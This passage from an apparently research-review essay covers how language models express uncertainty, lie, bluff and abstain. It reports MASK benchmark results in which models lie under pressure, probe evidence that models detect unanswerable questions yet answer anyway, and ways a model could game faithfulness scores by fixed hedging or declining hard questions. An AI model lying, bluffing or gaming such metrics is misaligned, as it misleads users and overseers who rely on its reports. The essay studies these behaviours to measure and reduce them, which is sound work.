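The best and worst models also distributed their confidence differently. Opus 4.6 used the whole range from low to high, and its answers were right more often as its confidence rose. Flash-Lite's confidence peaked near 25% and again between 80% and 100%. The upper peak contained a large number of wrong answers, especially on spatial and word-lookup questions, so high confidence was hardly a better sign of a correct answer than low confidence. Two peaks need not be a fault in themselves, because model G has two as well.

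On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to report 25% even though they guessed right far more often than that. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess, and models may have used it to mean "I don't know" rather than as an estimate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that stated probabilities may partly reflect the prompt. Their test also doesn't measure faithfulness, because it never checks whether a model would give the same answer again.

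### A fixed hedge scores well on faithfulness too

The cMFG score is more lenient toward uniform hedging than Yona and colleagues suggest. They reject such hedging as uninformative and propose faithfulness as the remedy because it judges each answer separately. But consider a model that adds "it's about fifty-fifty" to every answer, giving it a constant decisiveness of 0.5. The gap between its decisiveness and its confidence ranges from zero, when confidence is 0.5, to 0.5, when confidence is 0 or 1. Across evenly weighted confidence levels the gap averages 0.25, for a score of 0.75. A model that always said "probably", with a decisiveness of 0.7, would score 0.71.

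The 2026 paper gives 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. This is correct for a model that never hedges, but one that always hedges by the same moderate amount would score higher. Gemini Ultra's 0.70 in 2024 is below what a fixed hedge would score, and so are the recent scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The revised score covers only the range of confidence that a model uses, but a hedge fixed at the middle of that range would still score at least 0.75. GPT-4o mini's rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could therefore come partly from hedging more often, whether or not it hedged on the answers it was unsure of.

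A tester can guard against this by also reporting the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which a fixed hedge can't raise. In the 2024 study, the correlation was weak even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt. The trained models of 2026 are more convincing. Their scores are higher, and Liu and colleagues found that their stated confidence matched their intrinsic confidence at both low and high levels.

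Even a good correlation might not mean that a model detects its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it could learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. That rule would work well on PopQA, where rare names and unstable answers go together, but it would fail on questions about a famous person's obscure cousin, or on questions the model can answer correctly about an obscure person.

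The score also leaves out questions that the model declines, since a refusal contains no assertion to grade. In the 2024 study, one of the prompts that asked for hedges led models to decline 10% of the questions. A model could raise its score by declining every question it found hard to hedge, so the faithfulness score should be reported with the number of questions declined.

### Falsehoods that a model always repeats

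If a model gives the same wrong answer all 20 times and states it flatly, its decisiveness and confidence are both 1, so its faithfulness is also 1. Yona and colleagues raised this case themselves in 2024, with the example of a model that had learned from conspiracy forums and was confident in a false claim. Calibration might require this model to say "I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its internal state. They consider this an advantage of faithfulness over calibration.

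That point about honesty is reasonable, but it doesn't help a user who is told a falsehood with no warning. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues accept that such an error is still a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one", and call it an honest mistake that only more knowledge can correct. They therefore present faithful uncertainty as a complement to better knowledge. A faithfulness score can't stand alone, because a nurse checking a dose also needs to know how often the model is confidently wrong.

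### What graders and readers make of "probably"

Measuring faithfulness requires rating how decisive a phrase sounds, and early ratings matched human judgments poorly. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues added common hedges to 300 answers and compared the grader's ratings with survey respondents' ratings of the same hedges. The 2024 study's method had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings, while the *MetaFaith* method reached 0.67. Gani and colleagues later reported 0.88 for short texts with a newer grading model. The 2024 scores for prompts that produced hedges are therefore less reliable than the later ones.

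A model might instead use hedges in its own consistent way. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, a user could learn to read it that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this by calculating the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. Within one dataset, the average error in predicting a model's confidence from its hedges was 0.08 to 0.16. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

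Most models' hedges ranked in roughly the same order across datasets, but largely because unhedged sentences ranked consistently. With those sentences excluded, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user can therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

Human readers also interpret the same hedge differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) treats its meaning as a spread of probabilities. Averaging readers' interpretations loses this variation. Suppose half of readers take "probably" to mean 55% and half take it to mean 85%. The grader records a decisiveness of 0.70, and a model with 70% confidence gets a perfect score, although every reader has misjudged its confidence by 15 points. Hedging habits also vary between languages and cultures, and *MetaFaith* covered only English.

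Numbers would remove some of this ambiguity, but Yona and colleagues prefer words because most people find them more natural and because words can also convey the reason for a doubt. "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" might both express 60% confidence, but a user who reads the first can rephrase the question, while one who reads the second can look up the answer.

### Whether users want hedges

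A product designer might object that people prefer decisive answers and take constant hedging for incompetence. These preferences may partly explain why models sound so sure, since developers train them on human ratings. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns factual claims, not creative work. They add that a model could mark one date or one line of code in a long answer as uncertain and state the rest plainly.

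Two sets of human judgments compare one way of hedging with another, so neither shows that people would choose a hedged answer over a confident one. In *MetaFaith*, human judges preferred the replies written under the new prompts 83% of the time, but the alternative replies came from the same models given a simpler request to express uncertainty. The human ratings of the trained models in 2026 also compared two hedging methods.

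People's preferences may also matter less than what they do with the answer. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that expressions of doubt can make people less likely to rely too heavily on a model when looking for information. A user may find "I'm not sure, but" irritating and still benefit from it, provided the model uses it for answers that warrant doubt.

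## Whether a confident wrong answer is dishonest or mistaken

Yona and colleagues call a falsehood that a model always repeats an honest mistake. Şenol and colleagues would count the same falsehood against the model's honesty if the model stated it without hedging. The two groups define honesty differently, so they could agree on everything the model did and still reach different verdicts. On the belief account, an honest speaker says what it believes, so a sincere error is not dishonest. The grounds account requires an honest speaker to assert only what it has grounds for, which makes unsupported confidence a failure of honesty even if nobody meant to deceive.

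### The belief account and the MASK benchmark

Everyday usage supports the belief account. Few people would call a witness who misremembers a street name a liar rather than mistaken. The account also separates honesty from knowledge. Larger models know more, so they make fewer false statements on most tests of fact. A developer who calls such a test a measure of honesty can present a model as more honest when it only recalls more facts.

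Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test that separates lies from mistakes. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made so that someone will accept it as true, which excludes hallucinations. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and compare them with what it said under pressure. They use the correct answer only to calculate a separate accuracy score.

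Among the models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A test that measured only whether statements were true would not have shown this difference. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

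MASK does not cover cases where a model doesn't know the fact. If the model's answers to neutral prompts contradict each other, the testers record "no belief" and do not count a lie. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model with no stable beliefs would score 100%.

The belief account can also be stricter and require speakers to believe what they say. A student who bluffs in an oral exam fails this test even without believing that the answer is wrong. Under this version, whether a confident wrong answer is honest depends on whether the model in some way represents that it is guessing.

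### The grounds account

Şenol and colleagues take their idea of honesty from epistemic virtue theory, which judges thinkers by traits such as carefulness and humility. An epistemically honest agent asserts what it has justification for, qualifies what is uncertain and makes no claims about what it doesn't know. By this standard, a model can be right most of the time and still be dishonest if it states its guesses as confidently as what it knows.

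*The Polite Liar* (2025) reaches a similar view through the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars from people who don't care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. A model whose training rewards fluent, agreeable answers may produce them without regard for whether they are true. The paper proposes rewarding calibrated uncertainty, refusal when evidence is missing, and explicit sourcing. This is the best case for the grounds account because it identifies what is wrong with a confident guess without first establishing that the model believes anything.

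Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, define an honest act as one that gives the other party objective reasons to trust the speaker's cooperation. They argue that a speaker who says only what she believes can still be dishonest, and that what she may honestly say depends partly on her evidence and on what is at stake for the listener. Under their definition, a dishonest act need not be blameworthy. An accountant who lies to auditors because her boss has threatened her is still acting dishonestly, though she has an excuse. One could likewise call a model's unsupported confidence dishonest without blaming the model.

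But the same paper acknowledges honest mistakes and limits honesty to systems that can sensibly be treated as persons. If language models are not such systems, a confident wrong answer is only unreliable, like a reading from a broken thermometer, and is neither honest nor dishonest.

The grounds account is also hard to apply in practice because a model's grounds are hard to identify. A person can name the book or the colleague a claim came from, but a model has only a training corpus and a set of parameters, and it may invent the sources it names. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient avoids this problem by checking whether unhedged answers are true, but an answer can be true without being justified. A model that correctly guesses an Estonian mayor's name gets the same credit as one that learned it.

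### One sentence, four histories

A model asked where a minor painter was born might answer "Odense" with no sign of doubt when the correct answer is Aarhus. It could have come to give that answer in several ways.

| What lies behind "Odense" | Belief account | Grounds account |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned it from a good reference work with a misprint | Honest mistake | Honest mistake |
| The model is guessing, and nothing inside it registers the gap | Mistake | Failure |
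| The model is guessing, and the gap registers internally | Bluff | Failure |
| The model gives Aarhus whenever the question is neutral | Lie, if it is meant to mislead | Failure |

MASK exposes the last case by asking the model more questions. More questions can't reliably separate the two kinds of guess, the bluff and the mistake. Either model might name a different town on the next try, or the same one ten times, and either might report 95% confidence. If researchers ask a model whether it was guessing, they can't be sure where that reply came from either. To tell a bluff from a mistake, they have to look at what happens inside the model.

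### Signs that a model registers the gap

Their usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier like Wagner's that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe that reads a middle layer just before the first word of the reply separates the answerable questions in SelfAware from the unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (chance is 50%). Yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, so it appears to detect that these questions have no answer but reply to most of them anyway.

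The other results from that experiment make the gap look even wider. Llama abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than it did on the unanswerable ones. The probe also placed the unanswerable questions that Llama answered slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it declined, so the model's refusals don't follow whatever the probe detects.

This is still weak evidence of bluffing. A small language model labelled the replies, and only 15 were checked by hand. Wagner's results on the same dataset suggest that the probe may be detecting the style of the questions, and it may miss ordinary gaps in knowledge. The experiment also didn't test whether altering the activations would change the replies.

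*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) added several of the missing controls. Its 784 questions include some about obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, so a probe can't succeed merely by detecting a recent date. Kazei also trained classifiers on features of the question alone, such as its wording, length and subject, and measured how much more accurate each probe was than the best of these classifiers. The table gives that difference in percentage points. TriviaQA, like PopQA, is an existing set of factual questions.

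| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer (Kazei's questions) | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Correct answer or not (PopQA) | 4.4 | – | 24.9 |
| Correct answer or not (TriviaQA) | 9.6 | – | 21.3 |

A model can have an internal signal for whether it will refuse without much of one for whether it knows the answer. Qwen's activations show whether it is about to refuse, but that is weak evidence of whether it knows the answer. All 147 of its refusals on Kazei's questions concerned events after its cutoff. It got 156 questions about earlier events wrong and declined none of them. For obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, a probe for correctness did no better than a prediction from the question's features, so Qwen's naming the wrong actor looks like a mistake rather than dishonesty.

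Llama 3.2 3B's activations, by contrast, carried a good deal of information about whether its answer would be right. Most of the lead remained when Kazei removed the refusals (20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA), and the signal largely carried over from one set of questions to another. It is therefore at least plausible that this model is bluffing when it states a wrong answer flatly. Size doesn't explain the contrast, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been getting confidently wrong. The technical reports for Qwen and Gemma describe nothing similar, but no one has yet tested the explanation by training one model family with and without that stage.

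Kazei then pushed Qwen's activations along the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. With a strong enough push, nearly all of 30 wrong replies began with the words of a refusal, typically "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing those opening words into the reply had about the same effect. Pushing the opposite way turned 77% of the refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers intact. So the direction controls how the reply begins and is largely separate from the model's knowledge.

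Earlier work on larger models suggests another mechanism. According to Kazei, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model declines to answer by default, and that features for recognised people and things suppress this default. Research on Gemma 2 found the same mechanism. A familiar name can therefore stop the model from declining even if it never learned the fact in question, and it then makes a fluent guess.

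That mechanism doesn't clearly make the answer either dishonest or mistaken. The circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, so the model may have no sign that the birthplace is missing, which would make the answer a mistake. But the model's default was to decline, and familiarity, which is weaker than knowledge, overrode it. On the grounds account this is a clear fault, because recognising a painter's name is not evidence of where the painter was born. Qwen, by contrast, appears to answer by default, so a finding about one model may not apply to another.

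### Errors that come with little warning

A model can also be wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again in a new setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model now answered some of them incorrectly. They measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first word, the gap between that probability and the next most likely word's, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still had certainty above the threshold. They named these errors CHOKE, for certain hallucinations overriding known evidence.

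*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain. The study used more natural prompts, including some that simply asked for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulous. Depending on the model and prompt, models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they had the knowledge to answer, and 9% to 43% of those errors were made with high certainty.

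The researchers checked whether the model really had the knowledge by pushing its activations towards those of correct answers. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions whose answers the model supposedly knew, but only 5–7% of the other errors. The difference supports the way they sorted the errors, although most of those in the first group remained.

"Dishonest" is too strong a word for the errors on known questions, though Simhi and colleagues use it because the answer conflicts with the model's internal knowledge. MASK defines a lie as a statement that contradicts a belief and is intended to mislead, and its designers build a motive into each scenario instead of testing for the intention. Here the prompt asked for accuracy, so there was no apparent motive, and "Arctic fox" resembles a slip of the tongue. It isn't a confident substitution either, since the model had the fact, but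 it does show that low certainty doesn't accompany every error. Probes of the activations caught more of these high-certainty errors than methods based on certainty did, so some trace of the problem remained inside the model.

Missing context can produce stable errors in much stronger models. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, give the example of a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as the names in an exhibit. Another clause obliges the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that isn't in the exhibit. It answered wrongly when it saw the reporting clause without the definition, and correctly when it saw both.

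In a controlled test, Wu and Xiao wrote questions about invented workplaces where words had special meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 wrong, and on 41% of those it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further tries. On a subset of 456 questions, disagreement among the ten answers and the model's stated confidence each identified errors with an AUROC of 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for disagreement and 0.46 for stated confidence, which is close to guessing.

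Accuracy rose from 70% to 97% with the source's definition, but only to 71% with a definition that the model wrote from its own prior knowledge, so the missing information had to come from outside. On the belief account, these errors are good candidates for honest mistakes, because the model fills the gap with the usual meaning of a word before any doubt arises. However, Wu and Xiao measured answers and stated confidence, and didn't look for a sign of doubt in the activations. On the grounds account, the errors are harder to excuse, because contracts capitalise the terms they define, and a careful lawyer who saw "Trademarks" in an isolated clause would ask for the definition.

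### What stated confidence follows

If a model says it is 95% sure and is wrong, the number is insincere only if the model has some inner estimate and misstates it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tested what the number depends on. They had small Qwen and Llama models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it in the transcript with another one and measured how much the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones shifted.

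One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, to which the model had answered "architect". The shifts below are averages over many questions for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Replacement answer | Example | Shift towards high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | politician | −8.5 |
| The truth in other words | political leader | −8.2 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.7 |
| An unrelated phrase | board game | −8.7 |

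Replacing the wrong answer lowered the model's confidence, whether the replacement was the truth or another falsehood. Confidence depended on whether the answer was the one the model had chosen. Zhao and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that had little overlap with those that retrieve the fact. Weakening this set cut Qwen's calibration error on PopQA from 0.49 to 0.11.

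This makes stated confidence poor evidence of what a model believes about its own knowledge. A model can state high confidence in a guess without hiding any internal estimate. But the result covers only errors selected because inserting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence. In other errors, inserting the correct answer raised confidence, and a search found a different set of components, with no overlap in the top ten. Some components may therefore respond to whether an answer is true, even though those that inflate confidence don't.

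### What a probe shows about belief

A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from the activations, but not that the model believes it. Tree rings also contain information about a tree's age, though the tree has no beliefs. To count as a belief in even a modest sense, a state has to affect what the model does, for example by guiding its answers consistently across related questions. Ren and colleagues use that kind of test when they infer a belief from stable neutral answers. If nothing later in the model uses a signal, a confident error would be closer to a mistake than a bluff, however well a probe could read the signal.

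A probe that finds no gap at one point could miss one that appears a few words later. Kazei looked only at activations from just before the reply began, and acknowledges other research in which information about truth was strongest at the words of the answer itself.

To decide whether a given model's confident wrong answers are dishonest or mistaken, testers could collect ordinary facts that it gets wrong without hedging, under several neutral wordings, and match them with similar facts that it gets right. A probe trained on the model's activations for some topics would have to tell the two groups apart on other topics, and do so better than a classifier that sees only the questions. If probes failed throughout the model and at every word of the answer, a mistake would be the better explanation. If one succeeded, the testers would strengthen the signal it found and check whether the model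 hedged or declined where it had been wrong, while still giving the answers it had gotten right. Random changes of the same size should not have that effect, and weakening the signal should stop the model from hedging where it previously did.

Even a signal that can change behaviour might play no part in the model's usual replies, so the testers would also need to vary what the model gains by answering. If it declines a question when errors are penalised but states a name as fact when a hidden grader rewards guesses, and the signal accounts for the difference, that would be strong evidence of a bluff. The user in the second condition must want a true answer and not know about the reward. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that bluffing at poker isn't cheating, because the rules allow it, and a guess on a test that openly rewards guessing is similar. The same guess becomes a problem when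 someone takes it as a sincere statement.

The grounds account does not depend on most of this. If a model states painters' birthplaces without qualification but is right about only half of them, it has no grounds for stating them that way, regardless of what a probe finds.

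## Whether models can abstain better or only more often

The easiest way for developers to reduce confident wrong answers is to make a model decline more questions. A lower error rate could therefore mean that the model has become better at recognising what it doesn't know, or only that it now needs more confidence before it answers.

### Sliding along the curve and moving it

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 75 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gives each answer a confidence score. A tester withholds every answer that scores below some cut-off and counts the correct and wrong answers that remain. Each cut-off gives one point on a graph, with wrong answers along the bottom and correct answers up the side. The points form a curve that runs from 25 wrong and 75 correct, when nothing is withheld, down to zero of both, when everything is.

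If the scores are useless, the curve is a straight line, and cutting errors from 25 to 5 also cuts correct answers from 75 to 15. If the scores are perfect, the tester can remove all 25 errors and keep all 75 correct answers. Real scores fall in between.

Raising the cut-off moves a model along its curve without improving the curve itself. A better curve keeps more correct answers for the same number of errors. A model can achieve this by learning more facts or by getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong, but only the second is better abstention. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains on factual questions have come from learning more facts, and that many claimed reductions in hallucination are moves along the same curve. The Refusal Index stayed stable across prompts that changed refusal rates, which suggests that prompts also mostly move a model along its curve.

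### What it costs to cut errors

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers a model loses when it abstains more often but no better. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them right, and gave the right ones higher confidence scores on average, with a large overlap between right and wrong answers. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The table shows the loss when the model cuts its errors from 25% of all questions to 5%.

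| AUROC of the confidence score | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or higher | under 5% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model keeps 36 correct answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. To lower that share to 5% with the same simulated scores, the model would have to withhold more than 90% of its correct answers.

These figures come from invented data, but they don't depend much on the exact distributions. Two bell curves of equal width give losses of 52%, 27% and 7%. The losses depend more on the AUROC, which Yona and colleagues put at 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. One study they cite found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, using semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when a tester repeats the question. Another found 0.68 to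 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies. The models in both studies are now old.

Yona and colleagues also plotted the results that Haas and colleagues published for SimpleQA Verified in 2025. Most models declined few questions and made many errors, while others made fewer errors but gave fewer correct answers. No model answered nearly everything correctly. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't separate their errors from their knowledge.

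The empty corner is weaker evidence than the simulation. A model that knew half the answers and always recognised when it didn't know would make no errors, but it couldn't reach that corner because it would answer only half the questions. The plot also has only one point per model, so it doesn't show any model's curve. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both accuracy and attempted accuracy, so not every model traded one goal for the other.

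Claude Fable 5.2 comes much closer to the ideal on a different test, AA-Omniscience. But when it doesn't have a correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not, so its result is due more to knowledge than to abstention. This fits Yona and colleagues' account of where the gains come from.

Results from two pairs of OpenAI models are harder to reconcile with their pessimism. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini and gave only 8% fewer correct answers. At the simulation's AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors that much would have eliminated about 35% of the correct answers. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, o3 was right on 57.0% of all questions and 58.2% of those it attempted, which means it was wrong on about 41% of all questions. The published scores for the newer GPT-5 imply that it was right on about 56% and wrong on 31%.

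These are good trades for a user. But the newer models may also have been able to answer questions that the older ones couldn't, which would offset some of the correct answers lost to abstention. Neither comparison required the models to answer the questions they had declined, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better abstention.

### Confidence predicts abstention, but penalties hardly change it

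A model can abstain well only if it has a useful confidence signal and acts on it. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence in a four-phase study. GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain in the first phase and with one in the second. Its confidence in the first phase, based on the probabilities it gave the answer choices, predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant reference text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

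The third phase tested whether low confidence causes a model to abstain. The researchers pushed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, towards a low-confidence or a high-confidence state. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions under the strongest low-confidence push and on 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence push. This is good evidence of causation, but the extra abstentions were only a little better targeted than declining at random. Per hundred questions, Gemma gave about 50 right answers and 43 wrong ones under the high-confidence push, and about 20 right and 14 wrong under the low-confidence push. The extra abstentions removed 68% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones.

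GPT-4o seems to have used its confidence poorly too. On a separate batch of questions, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the same held on the main questions, the 43% of answers with the highest confidence would have been roughly 90% right. When GPT-4o chose which 43% to answer, it got 69% right. The prompt's false warning about questions with no correct option may explain part of the gap.

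*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that confidence guides abstention. Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, from 0 to 100, and let them abstain. By the break-even rule, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, neither the abstention rate nor the models' stated confidence changed much as the penalty rose. At penalties of 10 or more, where the rule requires at least 91% confidence, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%. Its decisions matched the rule on only 19% of the questions. Telling models to use their confidence made almost no difference.

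Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. All ten models scored higher on this exam. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering nothing, and much of the gain could have come from answering fewer questions. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models often have useful confidence signals but don't act on them is therefore too generous for this exam.

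### Whether models use a fixed threshold

The two findings would be compatible if each model declined a question whenever its confidence fell below a fixed internal threshold. Confidence would then predict which questions it declined, and a larger penalty would have no effect because it would change neither the confidence nor the threshold.

The fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment rules out the strict version of this idea. They told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it sometimes abstained even when its confidence was above the threshold. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. The prompt also described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have made it more attractive than leaving a blank.

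The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore come from models and prompts that already produced a fair number of abstentions.

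*I-CALM* helps explain why a stated threshold worked and a penalty didn't. It tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA and announced different points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The model's forced best guesses show which answers it had withheld when it abstained. The second column below extends the break-even rule to include the points for abstaining.

| Points: correct / wrong / "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Wrong among answers given | Would-be errors declined | Would-be correct answers kept |
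|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 28.5% | 78% | 68% |

GPT-5 mini behaved nearly the same under the points in the second and third rows, although one set favours answering almost anything and the other almost nothing. Only a large reward for "I don't know" made it much more cautious. Even then it gave 68% of its correct answers, although every answer lost it points on average.

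A confidence threshold for answering that changes with the prompt's wording fits the evidence better than a fixed one. Models respond when a prompt names a confidence level or makes abstention attractive, but they don't seem to work out what level of confidence a penalty implies. This is a reason to state the threshold next to the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose. The explanation is inferred from results on different models and tasks. To test it, researchers could give one model the same questions under two prompts, one that states the threshold as a percentage and one that states only the penalty.

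### Points and principles in the prompt

The full *I-CALM* prompt combines the points in the table's first row with a request for a confidence score and five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." The obvious alternative is to ask for an answer and a confidence score, then withhold the least confident answers. The table below compares the two methods on PopQA at the same number of answers, so neither can do better by declining more. It shows how many answers per hundred questions were correct and how many were wrong, calculated from the published rates.

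| | Plain question | Confidence cut-off | *I-CALM* prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 45 correct, 52 wrong | 38 correct, 18 wrong | 36 correct, 20 wrong |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 correct, 44 wrong | 47 correct, 23 wrong | 48 correct, 23 wrong |
| Llama 3 8B | 31 correct, 66 wrong | 19 correct, 26 wrong | 22 correct, 23 wrong |

Compared with a plain question, the prompt removed far more wrong answers than correct ones. Compared with the cut-off, it helped Llama, made little difference to Gemini and slightly hurt GPT-5 mini.

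The paper reports a 28.7% average improvement in abstention quality over the best baseline at matched coverage. It measures quality as the share of would-be errors a model declines minus the share of would-be correct answers it declines. On this measure, the invented models D and E would score 0.54 and 0.05. The average combines a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini, so most of it comes from Llama, a small model released in 2024. On the harder questions of SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini scored 0.11 with the prompt and 0.23 with the cut-off.

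Abstention quality also rose each time the researchers added an element to the prompt. For GPT-5 mini, it was 0.21 when the prompt set points for right and wrong answers, 0.38 when it also rewarded abstaining, and 0.44 when it also included the principles. But the share of questions answered fell at each step, from 85% to 69% to 56%. Abstention quality is zero for a model that answers or declines everything and highest somewhere in between, so a model that rarely abstains can raise it just by abstaining more often. When the researchers plotted all their settings for GPT-5 mini, the points lay close to a single curve, which suggests that the prompts mostly changed how cautious the model was.

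### What training to abstain adds

Training could do more than a prompt because it changes the model itself. *Abstain-R1* reports that abstention on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable ones rose together during training, so the model was not just declining more of everything. But if training changes both how a model answers and when it abstains, the error rate doesn't show which change reduced errors.

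Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two. They compared models trained to abstain with the same starting models plus an external cut-off, set so that both answered the same share of questions. If *c* is that share and *r*₀ the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, the error rate among the answers given is

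*r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*dis.

Here *G*ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. Suppose the starting model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and both methods decline 40 questions, including 32 of those errors. The cut-off leaves 18 errors in 60 answers, or 30%. If training has corrected a net three of those 60 answers, 15 errors remain, or 25%. The trained model then looks better at abstaining, even though both methods declined the same number of errors.

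Something close to this happened with TruthRL, a method that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, the starting models would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined. The figure was 84.6% for a cut-off based on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average *G*ans of about 5%.

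Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and left abstention to an external cut-off based on a probe. The table shows the average percentage of wrong answers among those the models gave. R-Tuning trains a model on examples labelled according to what the model knows, and UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

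| Abstention training | Trained model | Starting model with entropy cut-off | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Each row is set at the share of questions its trained model answered, so the rows aren't comparable with one another. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than an external cut-off on a model with no extra training. TruthRL did better than that cut-off but slightly worse on average than a model trained for accuracy and paired with a probe, though it did better than the probe method in 10 of 27 comparisons across three versions of its reward.

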